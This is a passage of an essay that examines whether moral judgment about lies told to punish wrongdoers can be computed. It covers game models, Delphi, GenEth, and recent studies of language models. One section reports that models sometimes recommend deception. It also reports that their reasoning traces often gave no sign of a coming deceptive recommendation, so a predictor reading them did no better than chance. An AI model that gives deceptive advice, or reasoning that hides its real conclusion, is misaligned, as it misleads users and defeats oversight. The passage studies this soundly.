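A fixed cost of lying deters one responder in each game. In the experiment, having to lie deterred people only in the selfish game, as in the last column. A fixed cost could still produce that result if no responder valued retaliation at between 1 and 3.5 tokens, but it would be odd for people to divide into those who would pay very little for revenge and those who would pay a lot.

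The cost of lying may also depend on how people were treated earlier. Suppose everyone who wants the unequal payments in the selfish game values them at 2 tokens, and people's costs of lying range evenly from 0 to 2.3 tokens. Those whose cost is below 2 tokens lie, which is 2/2.3 of them, or 87 per cent. That is close to the real figure after the giver sent nothing. If the costs stayed the same after the giver sent everything, 87 per cent of those who still wanted the payments would lie, but only about 60 per cent did. If kindness raises the top of the range to 3.3 tokens, the model gives 2/3.3, or 61 per cent.

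Alempaki and colleagues argue that this drop rules out a fixed cost, even one that varies between people, unless it is linked to how much they care about fairness. I think that goes too far, because it considers only whether a person wants the unequal payments and not how strongly. Suppose the cost ranges from 0 to 3.3 after both kinds of treatment, and resentment makes the payments worth 2.85 to people who have received nothing. The share who lie is then 86 per cent after bad treatment and 61 per cent after good treatment. So the drop rules out a fixed cost only if the people who want the payments want them equally strongly in both cases. A cost that changes with treatment and weaker resentment after good treatment are both good explanations of the drop, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

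The model predicts that people will lie more when they think someone meant to hurt them, and less when revenge costs more. If the spiteful lie costs 2 tokens instead of 1, only two of the four responders still tell it, even with no moral cost. But a programmer who can choose r and c freely for each person can fit almost any result afterwards. The model would be more useful if someone estimated r and c in one game and used them to predict choices in another.

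### From tokens to testimony

A model could predict every lie correctly without showing that any of them was justified. The parameter c measures how reluctant a person is to lie. It might fall after bad treatment because the wrongdoer has forfeited the right to the truth, or because an angry person stops thinking about that right, and the person's choices would be the same in either case.

The random draws give some reason to distrust these choices as a guide to forfeiture. Nearly 70 per cent of responders told the selfish lie to a giver who had done nothing to them and so had forfeited nothing. Even the giver who deliberately sent nothing broke no promise and took nothing that belonged to the responder. If c falls for that giver, it tracks the responder's disappointment at least as well as the giver's guilt.

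The stakes in the experiment were also tiny. A successful lie cost the giver 6 tokens, or £3, and the rules allowed the responder to send any message. Vera would be breaking a legal duty and could go to prison herself, so m is heavily negative for her. The beating probably makes r far larger than it was in the laboratory, but nobody knows whether r increases more than the risk does, and most of Alempaki's responders would not pay even 2 tokens for revenge.

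No one has measured c for perjury either. If people feel free to lie because the hearer has wronged them, Vera should find it easier to lie to Karl than to the court. If they feel free because the person the lie harms has wronged them, she should find both lies about equally easy. An experiment could test this by letting responders lie either to the giver or to a neutral referee who then fines the giver. It could also have responders retaliate for a friend instead of for themselves, which would be closer to Vera's reasons for lying.

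## Language models faced with lies and wrongdoers

A model with r and c can only be applied to a game whose payments somebody has written down. A language model, a statistical system trained on very large amounts of text, takes a description in ordinary words and returns a verdict in seconds, so Vera could type in both versions of her case. Researchers have tested language models on dilemmas close to hers, but they did not design any of the tests below for lies told to punish.

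### A model trained on verdicts

Delphi, a program that researchers in Seattle put online in 2021, was an early attempt to teach a language model moral judgment directly. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) started with a model that could already answer commonsense questions and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. A user typed in a situation and Delphi returned a short verdict. It returned "it's wrong" for "killing a bear" and for killing one to please a child, but "it's OK" for killing one to save a child.

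Delphi's behaviour looks like a default rule with exceptions, but it learned the exceptions from examples rather than from written rules. The kind of example mattered more than the number. Jiang and colleagues found that a smaller model trained only on bare situations such as "ignoring", which made up about 7 per cent of the data, did worse than one trained on a random 1 per cent that included situations with some context. A model of this kind could presumably learn that a lie to a murderer differs from a lie to a friend, but only if its examples identify the person being lied to.

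Delphi correctly judged 92.8 per cent of situations it had not seen, against 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time. The figure seems to come from human evaluations, in which a judgment counted as correct if at least two of three crowdworkers found it plausible. The comparison overstates Delphi's advantage. When GPT-3 was given 30 sample judgments to imitate, it trailed by only 7.3 percentage points on open questions and 12.7 on yes-or-no questions. On 259 cases that Jiang and colleagues wrote to test sensitivity to context, Delphi scored 88.7 per cent and GPT-3 scored 75.4 per cent at best.

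Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi is inconsistent and has pervasive biases. Even some of their examples meant to show how well it handles context are not reassuring. Delphi classified mixing bleach with ammonia as dangerous, but mixing them "for an experiment" as okay, although the gas is just as toxic. It classified speaking loudly in a library as rude, and gave the same verdict when the speaker was loud because he had lied to people that the library was on fire, so the verdict did not account for the lie. If Vera had typed "telling the court I saw the man who beat my brother", it would have been hard to know which part of the sentence determined Delphi's verdict.

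### Whether a majority of verdicts is a verdict

Within weeks, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected to the whole project in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They criticized the data, in part. A Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly supplied all or much of three of the five source collections. Where the collections recorded who the annotators were, most were white and lived in the United States. Some of the judgments were also not moral ones. For example, Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible health advice, but drinking it doesn't wrong anyone.

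Better data could fix these problems, but the main objection would remain. Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it captures what people think rather than what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that returning "it's wrong" amounts to guidance on how to act, whatever the program's makers call it. Disagreement among annotators is useful for describing a population, but Delphi had to discard it to return a single verdict.

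Averaging people's answers works for some questions. Talat and colleagues recall a contest, reported in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the mean of their guesses came very close. Someone could check that answer by weighing the ox, but no measurement can settle whether Vera's lie was wrong. Majorities have also been badly wrong. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views of the Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could reproduce that prejudice.

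A majority can also contradict itself when none of its members does. Suppose that three annotators answer three questions about Vera's lie to the court, and that all of them think the lie is excused only if the first two answers are yes:

| | May one lie to get a guilty man punished? | Is Karl's confession good enough proof of guilt? | Is Vera's lie excused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
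| Second annotator | Yes | No | No |
| Third annotator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but a program trained on the bottom row would learn the inconsistent judgments that such lies are permissible, that the proof is good enough, and that Vera is not allowed to lie.

Delphi's makers could have avoided part of the objection by having it report how annotators voted. "Seven in ten annotators would excuse this lie" describes the annotators' judgments and leaves Vera to decide what to make of them, though she could still ask who the annotators were.

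In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi by appealing to John Rawls, whose ideal and non-ideal theory Korsgaard borrowed. Rawls thought that ethics has to work both from the bottom up, by adjusting our principles to fit our considered judgments, and from the top down, by rejecting widely held judgments that justice rules out. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a first step from the bottom up only. That description is reasonable, and it concedes a good deal to Talat and colleagues, because the missing top-down part is the one that could distinguish justified verdicts from popular ones.

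Jiang and colleagues make a better argument when they observe that automated systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants. Leaving such a system without moral training doesn't make its decisions neutral. Talat and colleagues would rather restrict the system directly. They point out that a seat belt protects people without understanding ethics or making moral judgments. They also worry about who is responsible for a system's verdicts. If Vera lied on Delphi's advice and went to prison, she would have nobody to complain to, because the crowdworkers never saw her case, Delphi cannot be held to account, and its makers can say that it only repeats what people think.

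### Honesty at a price

General-purpose models have since replaced specialised ones like Delphi in most of this research. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tested how such models advise people when honesty would cost them money. In one dilemma from DoubleBind, a set they wrote for the study, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis. The user can say nothing or correct the manager and lose a raise, which varies from $1,000 to $100,000. They also added financial costs for honesty to an existing collection, DailyDilemmas, in which, for example, a competitive gamer can report a bug or exploit it to win the prize money.

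Yuan and colleagues tested six openly available models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, along with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They labelled the two options A and B in random order and measured the probability each model assigned to each letter. The models either had to answer at once or first wrote out their reasoning, in some runs for exactly 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

When they had to answer at once, the models favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time, and less often when it required a greater sacrifice. Reasoning made them more honest. The open models were generally more honest the more sentences of reasoning they wrote, but the amount made almost no difference for Gemini. Deliberation seems to have the opposite effect on people, who were more honest under time pressure in two earlier experiments that Yuan and colleagues cite. Longer reasoning may therefore not make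 a model better at predicting what people in Vera's position would do.

"Deceptive" in these dilemmas covers a good deal of conduct that a rule against lying would allow, so the 80 per cent is not a rate of truth-telling. On the traditional definition, a person who silently accepts undeserved praise hasn't lied, because she has made no statement, and neither has a gamer who exploits a bug. The temptation also differs from Vera's. The user in DoubleBind gives up money by being honest, which makes the dishonest option look greedy, whereas Vera would give up Karl's punishment. A model that advises people to forgo a raise might still recommend lying for the sake of a brother who can no longer walk.

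People who ask a model for a verdict can also read its reasoning to try to learn why it chose one side. Yuan and colleagues tested how much the reasoning reveals. They took reasoning traces from one model, half of which ended in an honest recommendation and half in a deceptive one, cut each one off before it revealed the decision, and had Gemini predict the ending. Gemini correctly identified about 97 per cent of the honest traces but only about 53 per cent of the deceptive ones, which Yuan and colleagues describe as no better than chance.

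The traces do help predict deception. Out of 100 honest and 100 deceptive traces, Gemini would label 3 of the honest ones and 53 of the deceptive ones as deceptive, so it would be right in 53 of its 56 predictions of deception. The bigger problem is the 47 deceptive traces it would miss, which read like traces that end in honesty. Many traces simply listed points for and against, so Vera could read a thousand words of balanced advice and then a recommendation to lie that nothing before it had suggested.

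### Verdicts that change with the wording

Deceptive recommendations were also less stable than honest ones. When Yuan and colleagues reworded a dilemma without changing its meaning, or ran the model again on the same words, many deceptive recommendations became honest, while honest ones mostly stayed honest. Adding random noise to the model's internal activity had a similar effect. They infer that deception occupies smaller and less stable regions of the model's internal space, and that reasoning increases honesty because it moves the model through this space, which tends to take it out of those regions.

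The flips alone don't establish this. Suppose a model answers every dilemma by a weighted lottery and is honest in 80 runs out of 100. A second run will reverse a deceptive first answer 80 per cent of the time, but an honest one only 20 per cent of the time. A lottery has no regions, so deception looks fragile here only because it is rare.

Another of their tests is less open to this objection. They took two runs that had ended in the same recommendation, moved in small steps from the internal state of one to that of the other, and checked whether the recommendation changed along the way. In one Gemma model, it stayed the same on all 192 paths between honest runs but on only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. In a Qwen model, it stayed the same on every path of both kinds, and a gap of a few percentage points appeared only after they added noise. The geometric difference between honest and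 deceptive runs may be real in some models but slight in others.

Whatever the explanation, a single answer from a model gives Vera only one sample of the answers it might give. The models also favoured whichever option came last, and reasoning reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Suppose a model gives "lie to Karl" a probability of 0.6 when it is option B and 0.35 when it is option A. If Vera asks only once, the model will seem to recommend or reject the lie depending on how she orders the options. The average over both orders is 0.475, which is close to no opinion.

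Different models mostly changed their answers on different dilemmas. Yuan and colleagues listed, for each model, the dilemmas in which reasoning turned a deceptive answer into an honest one. When two models' lists were combined, an average of only 17 per cent of the dilemmas appeared on both. If some feature of the dilemmas were responsible, such as the size of the price, the lists should have overlapped more. It is therefore risky to use something in Vera's story to explain why one model changed its answer about her.

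### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

A verdict also depends on the question asked. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment on whether to report a crime when the witness may be close to the culprit. The researchers varied the crime (assault, fraud or burglary), its severity (four levels), and the culprit's relation to the witness (stranger, acquaintance, friend or family member). The worst assault was beating a person "until they sustain fractures and need hospital care", which is similar to what Karl did.

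They asked three questions about each situation: Is it right to report it? Do people report it? Do you report it? With several wordings of each crime and relationship, this gave 1,296 prompts, which they sent to six models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each model had to answer yes or no and give a reason.

Every model favoured reporting in more than 90 per cent of cases in a typical situation when asked what is right, and who the culprit was made little difference. When asked whether people do report, the models answered yes only about half the time, and much less often when the culprit was a friend or relative. When asked what they themselves would do, they said they would report more than 90 per cent of the time on average. In one case where a burglar is the witness's best friend, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him is right because friendship should not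 outweigh the duty to act, but that people don't report in such cases because loyalty overrides the impulse to report.

These two answers are compatible, since people often fail to do what is right. The researchers still treat the gap as a weakness, because advice that ignores loyalty may seem detached from how people live. Whether it is a weakness depends on what the advice is for. A person who asks whether to report her brother for a serious assault may want to hear what is right because she knows what she is inclined to do. But the gap matters for prediction, because a program that used the models' answers about what is right, or about what they would do, to estimate human conduct would greatly overestimate how often people report wrongdoing.

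It is less certain that the models' forecasts are accurate. The researchers compared them with four people's answers on 80 situations and found a high average rank correlation of 0.94. However, they had asked those people whether each case *should* be reported, and their own results show that this differs from whether people report it. Both answers probably rise with the severity of the crime and fall with closeness to the culprit, which would be enough to make the rankings agree. The four people all agreed in only 61 per cent of cases. Four versions of another model, OLMo, differed far more in their forecasts of what people do, predicting that people would report anywhere from 11 to 78 per cent of crimes.

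Missing answers could also distort the results for the third question, which asked what the model would do. The researchers report usable replies to over 95 per cent of prompts, but DeepSeek's model gave usable replies to only 82 per cent of those asking this question. They attribute missing replies mainly to technical faults, which may be right, but the same model answered nearly every prompt of the other two kinds. If it said yes in nine out of ten usable replies and would have said no in all the missing ones, its true rate of reporting would be about 74 per cent.

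*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* is about witnesses who are close to the culprit, so loyalty gives them a reason to stay silent and fairness a reason to speak. Vera is close to the victim, so loyalty and the wish to see a wrong punished both give her reason to speak, but to get Karl convicted she would have to lie. The models readily recommend reporting crimes, which suggests they would advise Vera to take Karl's confession to the police. She can do that honestly, but her report would not convict him. Data on honest reporting cannot show whether the models would then recommend lying.

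"Do you report it?" is also an odd question to ask a chatbot, which has seen no crime, has nobody to call and faces no consequences for saying yes. Yuan and colleagues state explicitly that they measured what models recommend, not what a model would do under stress. People are known to judge one way and act another. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently when they had to act in virtual reality than when they read about them. There is no obvious reason to expect a smaller gap between judgment and action in a program that learned from what people write.

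### The same dilemma in nine languages

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six models, in nine languages, to rate the acceptability of various acts from 1 to 5. He wanted to know whether models would rate getting around institutions, for example by bribing a traffic officer, as more acceptable when prompted in the language of a country where those institutions are corrupt.

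Lies to friends and partners appear only among the comparison cases. One person fakes illness to get out of a friend's celebration, another praises a friend's mediocre work, and a third hides a serious diagnosis from a partner who wants children. None of the people deceived had done anything wrong. Powdthavee pooled these three cases with six about fair shares and loyalty, so there is no separate result for deception.

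In the first of two studies, with about 48,000 ratings, the language of the prompt accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation. Ratings of the comparison cases differed between languages by about a fifth of a point. The nearest result to a difference over honesty was that DeepSeek's model, in Mandarin, was more lenient about the comparison cases than four Western models were (2.12 against 1.79). This difference almost disappeared in the second study. These results suggest that the models judge a lie to a friend much the same way in every language, although averages over nine cases could hide a disagreement about one of them.

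Powdthavee's result on institutions bears on Vera's lie to the court. He wrote two versions of each institutional case. In one, he stated outright that the institution was failing, for instance that contesting the officer's charge rarely works. In the other, he stated only that outcomes vary. The models' answers differed more between languages in the vague cases than in the comparison cases (p = 0.007), but not clearly more or less in the explicit cases than in the comparison cases (p = 0.14). He suggests that an explicit mention of corruption triggers a uniform response that developers have trained into the models, and that vagueness lets differences between languages show.

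If that is right, Vera would get a more standard answer by writing "the courts here are corrupt" than by writing "the courts don't always get it right". But the direct comparison between vague and explicit cases, which Powdthavee had named in advance as the main test, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). He also used one translation per language for each vague case but averaged two for each explicit and comparison case. A clumsy phrase in one Thai translation would therefore have twice the effect on a vague case as on the others, which could make languages appear to disagree more over the vague cases even if vagueness had no effect.

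### The model's own lies and its advice to Vera

So far the models have judged or recommended what other people do, but developers can also make rules about what a model itself may say. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, said that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, and that this includes white lies. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec said that the assistant should not mislead the user by default. Neither rule, as worded, depends on whether the listener has done wrong. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude should be as truthful with Karl as with anyone else. This puts the rule closer to Kant's position than to Constant's, although "basically never" is weaker than Kant's "never".

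Such a rule against a chatbot's own lies covers only part of Vera's case. If Karl asked a chatbot whether a camera had recorded him, and it falsely said yes to frighten him into confessing, it would break the rule. If Vera asked the same chatbot to write her a convincing message about a camera, the lie would be hers, because the chatbot would assert nothing to Karl. The rule doesn't settle whether the chatbot should help her deceive him.

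An adviser who never lies could still help with perjury. Vera might ask what courts look for in an eyewitness, and every sentence of the answer could be true. Anthropic's rule does limit how the chatbot can try to stop her. It forbids protective lies, such as telling Vera that the court is certain to find her out when the chatbot doesn't know that, even if the lie is meant to prevent a false conviction or keep her out of prison.

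It would not be hard to test the dilemma itself with these methods. A test could present a model with both versions of Vera's case and ask what is right, what people do and what the model would do. Offering the options in both orders and using five wordings of each prompt would make 60 prompts, or 1,200 answers at 20 runs each. A second set, in which Karl is about to attack again, would turn the punitive lies into protective ones. If the model excused the protective lies and condemned the punitive ones in every wording and order, it would at least be responding to that difference rather than to how the question was presented.

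Those answers would still be opinions about lying. Testing whether a model lies to punish would mean putting it in a situation where it could, perhaps as the responder in the token game after a giver has sent it nothing. None of these studies did that. The result would also need careful interpretation, because a person who gives up a token to hurt the giver loses 50 pence, while a model has no use for the money and so loses nothing.

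## Arguments over whether moral judgment can be computed

The programs described so far all make some mistake on a case like Vera's, but that doesn't show that every future program must. Even their faults support one argument for writing moral theories as programs. A program can't supply a missing premise, as human readers often do without noticing, so writing one exposes premises that prose can hide. Ganascia had to add a line declaring a lie better than a murder, for example, and Singh's proof against lying turned out not to use her point about trust.

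Defenders of computation also need to explain how a program could handle conflicts like Herbie's, where every option breaks a duty. They usually answer that the program can weigh the duties against each other. The best-known theory of duties that have weight comes from W. D. Ross.

### Ross's duties

Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. He thought he should break the promise, but that it would still matter morally. The promise creates a *prima facie* duty, his term for a feature of an act that would make the act our duty if no other feature mattered morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this idea the most innovative part of his theory.

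Ross listed duties to keep promises, make up for our own wrongs, return favours, bring about justice, do good, improve ourselves and avoid injuring others, but he didn't claim the list was complete. He counted lying as a kind of promise-breaking, because a person who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie. He took justice to mean distributing happiness according to merit, so if Karl is happier than he deserves, Vera has some duty to change that. But prison would injure Karl, and Ross thought the duty not to injure people was stricter than the duty to do them good.

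Ross did not think adding up good results settles such conflicts. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Ross thought we should keep the promise unless the difference were much larger. A utilitarian can reply that breaking a promise also weakens trust, which does more than one unit of harm. Ross answered with the case of two dying men who have only each other for company. If one has made the other a promise, it binds him even though nobody else will ever learn whether he kept it. By the same reasoning, Vera's lie to Karl would count against her even if nobody ever found out.

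Ross was certain of the duties themselves, but he thought our view of what to do in a particular case is only ever a probable opinion, which we can't deduce from any principle. He compared this to judging a poem, whose overall beauty we can't work out from a list of its good and bad qualities.

### Learning a principle from experts

In *GenEth* (2014), Susan Leigh Anderson, the philosopher who criticised Asimov's laws, and the computer scientist Michael Anderson try to find the kind of principle that Ross thought did not exist. Their program, also called GenEth, learns from cases on which ethicists agree. Ross would have approved of at least the data, since he regarded the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics.

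An ethicist gives each option a whole-number score on each duty, positive if the option satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The program then subtracts one option's scores from the other's. In one case, a driver keeps drifting out of his lane with nothing ahead of him, and the car's computer could take over. Taking over scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, and leaving him alone scores the reverse. The differences are +2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy, and the ethicists prefer that the computer take over.

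GenEth learns a principle made up of clauses, each of which sets minimum differences. At first the minimums are so low that any option counts as preferable to any other. The program raises them until no option that the ethicists rejected counts as preferable. If this leaves out an option that they preferred, the program adds a clause to cover it.

Anderson and Anderson don't discuss lies told to punish someone, but their method needs only scores. The scores below are invented. In version 2, Vera's lie to Karl breaks no oath and may not work. If she says nothing to him, he stays free, but no court has acquitted him. Each score is therefore half the corresponding score in version 1.

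| | Honesty | Justice | Avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to the court | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Tell the court the truth | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Difference in version 1 | −4 | +4 | −2 |
| Lie to Karl | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Say nothing to Karl | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Difference in version 2 | −2 | +2 | −1 |

If the three duties have equal weight, the differences add up to −2 for the lie to the court and −1 for the lie to Karl, so Vera should tell neither lie. If justice counts double, they add up to +2 and +1, so she should tell both. There are no fixed weights under which Vera may lie to Karl but not to the court, because each difference for the lie to the court is exactly twice the one for the lie to Karl, so the two sums always have the same sign.

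Many people would probably want that combination, and a principle with two clauses can produce it. The first clause selects an option that is at least 3 points more honest than the alternative, so it selects the truth in court. The second selects an option that is at least 1 point more just and at most 3 points less honest, so it selects the lie to Karl. It does not select perjury, which is 4 points less honest than telling the truth.

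Anderson and Anderson say they use clauses because they had already proved that fixed weights cannot capture such relationships between duties. This seems to conflict with Dyoub and colleagues' description of the Andersons' earlier program, MedEthEx, as choosing the act with the greatest weighted sum. Fixed weights would, however, have been enough for the six driving cases in the Andersons' paper. Assigning a weight of 2 each to staying in lane and preventing harm to people, and 1 to each of the other duties, gives the ethicists' answer in all six cases.

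The principle that GenEth learned from those six cases is also faulty because it can rank each of two options above the other, which a weighted sum cannot do. Suppose a driver can either stay in his lane and hit a pedestrian or swerve safely into an empty lane. One clause prefers any option that is better at staying in lane, so it favors staying, while another prefers any option that is better at preventing harm, so it favors swerving. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle, as this one certainly would.

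In a test of the program GenEth, five ethicists each answered 28 questions and agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. One of them was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases the program had learned from. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment.

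They would surely disagree more about Vera's case. Anderson and Anderson believe that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, so by their standard GenEth should not decide this one. GenEth could still show whether two ethicists see different features in the case or weigh the same features differently, which would help them argue about it.

### Adding desert to game theory

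Vera's table represents Karl's crime only through the scores for justice. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggest combining machine learning with game theory to represent past acts more directly. Game theory can represent a situation as a tree showing each person's possible moves, in order, and what everyone receives at the end.

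In Conitzer and colleagues' main example, one player has $100 and can give some of it to another, and the experimenter triples the gift. If she gives $50, the other player receives $150. He might return $75, which leaves her with $125. If both players care only about money, he will return nothing, and since she can foresee this, she will give nothing. People generally give money in both roles. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that many of them think it wrong to keep everything after someone has trusted them. Making the second player care about the first player's welfare would not capture this, because what he owes her depends on what she did.

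Conitzer and two other researchers had earlier designed a method that solves a game, changes the players' preferences based on the solution, and then solves the game again. Applied to this game, the method makes the second player want the first to get back at least what she gave.

That method deals with repaying trust, so Vera's case would need a different one. The tree's starting point would also matter. If it begins when the court questions Vera, the attack is already over, and the tree is the same whether Karl is guilty or innocent. Conitzer and colleagues anticipate this problem, noting that when what someone deserves depends on acts outside the game, as with a convicted criminal, the programmer may have to add that to the tree. The tree could instead begin with Karl's decision to attack Vera's brother. The program would then have a record of the attack, but it would still need a rule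 for how much suffering the attack deserves.

Machine learning might supply that rule. Conitzer and colleagues propose describing dilemmas by features such as harm, fairness and loyalty, asking people which acts are wrong, and training a program on their answers. The verdict from game theory could be one of the features, and the learned results could show what that analysis had left out. They also think combining many people's views could cancel out individual mistakes, though not mistakes that most people share.

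People's moral verdicts also change with the wording and order of the questions. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a program meant to predict those verdicts has to reproduce these changes, while a program meant to make coherent judgments may have to avoid them.

### Reasons that change sides

In Vera's table, Karl's imprisonment is a harm and so counts against the lie. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy would question this. He is a particularist, someone who thinks the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. For example, the suffering a statement will cause its subject counts against making it if he is innocent, but perhaps in favour if he is guilty. Ross thought that a feature such as harm always counts the same way, even when other duties outweigh it. If Dancy is right, a program can't use one fixed rule for how harm counts.

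A follower of Ross can reply that Karl's suffering is always bad and that justice is a separate reason, which may outweigh it. Some retributivists will not accept this, because they see nothing bad in deserved suffering. A programmer can accommodate them by letting features interact. Let s be the amount of suffering, and let g be 1 if the person is guilty and 0 if he is innocent. The value of the suffering could then be

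(2g − 1)s

which for 3 units of suffering is −3 if he is innocent and +3 if he is guilty. In a program made of default rules, guilt would be an exception to the rule that suffering counts against an act.

Other conditions matter besides guilt. Karl's suffering might not count in favour of the lie if he had been insane at the time of the attack or had already served a sentence for it. Each new condition may interact with all the others. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty in over a million. A particularist will say that there is always another condition to add. The Americans whom MacIntyre questioned seem to have recognised this when they ended their list with "etc."

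A program may not need a complete list if it can revise the one it has. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, describe a program that learns which answers a customer-service chatbot should not give. In the first example, the chatbot says without evidence that a product is a healthy way to lose weight. The program infers from this that every answer is unethical. A second example, of an acceptable answer with evidence behind it, leads the program to narrow the rule to answers without evidence. Later examples lead it to extend the rule to answers that spread false beliefs. Similarly, when two cases in GenEth have identical scores but opposite verdicts, an ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale.

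People learn exceptions this way too, so it is unfair to demand a finished list from a program. But the program can revise its list only after somebody has noticed a new kind of case, judged it and described it in terms the program can use. In Dyoub and colleagues' example, a trainer does all three.

A neural network needs no written list, because it can learn interactions that nobody has named. Anderson and Anderson mention one that Marcello Guarini trained to classify cases of killing and letting die by their motives and consequences. Particularism counts against a program that decides new cases by itself, because the next case may contain a new condition that reverses the verdict. It doesn't show that networks like Guarini's must predict people's verdicts badly, or that a program can't derive what a theory implies if the theory states its own rules.

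### What a virtuous person knows

In his 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason", the philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody can codify a virtuous person's judgment. However thoughtfully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will in some cases give an answer that seems wrong even to their author.

McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to add 2. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, believing he is continuing in the same way. His answers up to 1000 fit both what the teacher meant and what he understood. McDowell concluded that even in arithmetic, continuing a series correctly depends on responses that people share, and that it is a mistake to expect something firmer in ethics.

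He also thought that weighing misdescribes how a virtuous person decides. If she sees that an act would be cowardly, the safety it would bring her is no reason to do it in that situation, not even an outweighed one. If perjury is like this, a virtuous Vera would see Karl's conviction as no reason to commit it. In the table, however, the lie gets 4 points for justice, which other duties must outweigh. A programmer could set the score for justice to 0 whenever an option involves perjury, but on McDowell's view, no rule will specify every case in which a score should be 0.

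The best reply is that a program can compute something that nobody can codify. McDowell attacked the idea of a code that a person could state and then apply without being virtuous. A language model is a program that contains billions of numbers but no such code. If a computer could simulate the physical processes in a brain, some program would return a virtuous person's verdicts, even if nobody could express its rule in moral terms.

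That may be true, but it doesn't tell us how to recognise the program. Two programs could match a virtuous person on ten thousand past cases and still give different verdicts on Vera's, just as the pupil and the teacher agreed until they reached 1000. Somebody would have to ask the virtuous person which program was right. This is a serious problem for a program that is supposed to decide what Vera should do. It also means that a theorem prover can derive very little from virtue ethics' instruction to "do what a virtuous person would do". But a program can still predict most people's verdicts without anyone knowing whether those people are virtuous.

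### The halting problem

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, use a mathematical proof instead of hard cases. In their example, a villain who wrote the software for a railway switch claims to have repented and hands over all of its code. A robot must keep her in custody if some input would make the software send a train towards workers on the track, and release her otherwise. The code contains all the information needed to determine the right choice, but Englert and colleagues prove that no program can make the right choice every time.

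Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can solve this problem in every case. Suppose one could, and call it Oracle. Somebody could then write another program, Contrary, which takes a program's code and uses Oracle to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. Contrary runs forever if Oracle predicts that the program would stop, and stops if Oracle predicts that it would run forever. When Contrary receives its own code, it does the opposite of what Oracle predicts, so Oracle cannot be right in every case.

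The proof about the railway switch then runs as follows:

1. Take any program, which can be called B, together with its input.
2. Write switch software that receives a string of signals and runs B for as many steps as there are signals.
3. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it sends the train along the safe track.
4. The software is therefore dangerous for some string of signals if B eventually stops, and harmless if B runs forever.
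5. A robot that could always recognise dangerous switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

If B stops at step 1,000,000, the switch works correctly for every string of fewer than a million signals, so a robot that tested all of those strings would find nothing wrong. The switch software always finishes quickly, so the villain could truthfully promise that it never gets stuck, but this would not help the robot.

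The proof is sound, but it shows only that no program gets every case right. A robot can still confirm that many programs are harmless, including any that has no instruction to switch a train towards the workers. It can also eventually identify every dangerous program by trying longer and longer strings. But it can't always establish that a harmless program is harmless. The proof also depends on strings having no maximum length. If a real switch accepts at most a fixed number of signals, a robot could in principle test every string, though there might be far too many to test in practice.

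Englert and colleagues acknowledge that such cases might be rare and artificial, and they make no claim about whether a human guard could do better. They worry that governments might use the proof to excuse war crimes by their autonomous weapons. They recommend requiring manufacturers to prove that their software meets its specification, with a proof that a theorem prover such as Isabelle can check. The halting problem does not rule out such proofs, as Motherboard noted in an article about the paper.

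The robot knows that it should release the villain if her software is harmless, but it doesn't know whether the software is harmless, so it doesn't face a moral difficulty either. The proof therefore limits programs that decide what to do and programs that derive verdicts from a theory in which only consequences matter. It doesn't affect predictions of what people would say about the villain. A theory that forbids false testimony also avoids the problem, since Vera doesn't have to forecast anything to know that she did not see Karl.

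Passamonti (2024) draws a much stronger conclusion from the halting problem, arguing in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* that machines cannot be moral agents if they learn their moral principles from data. He treats moral reasoning as checking whether an act has some moral property and is consistent with all the agent's earlier commitments. He argues that because no program can tell in general which programs will stop, nobody can guarantee that such a machine will always reach a decision.

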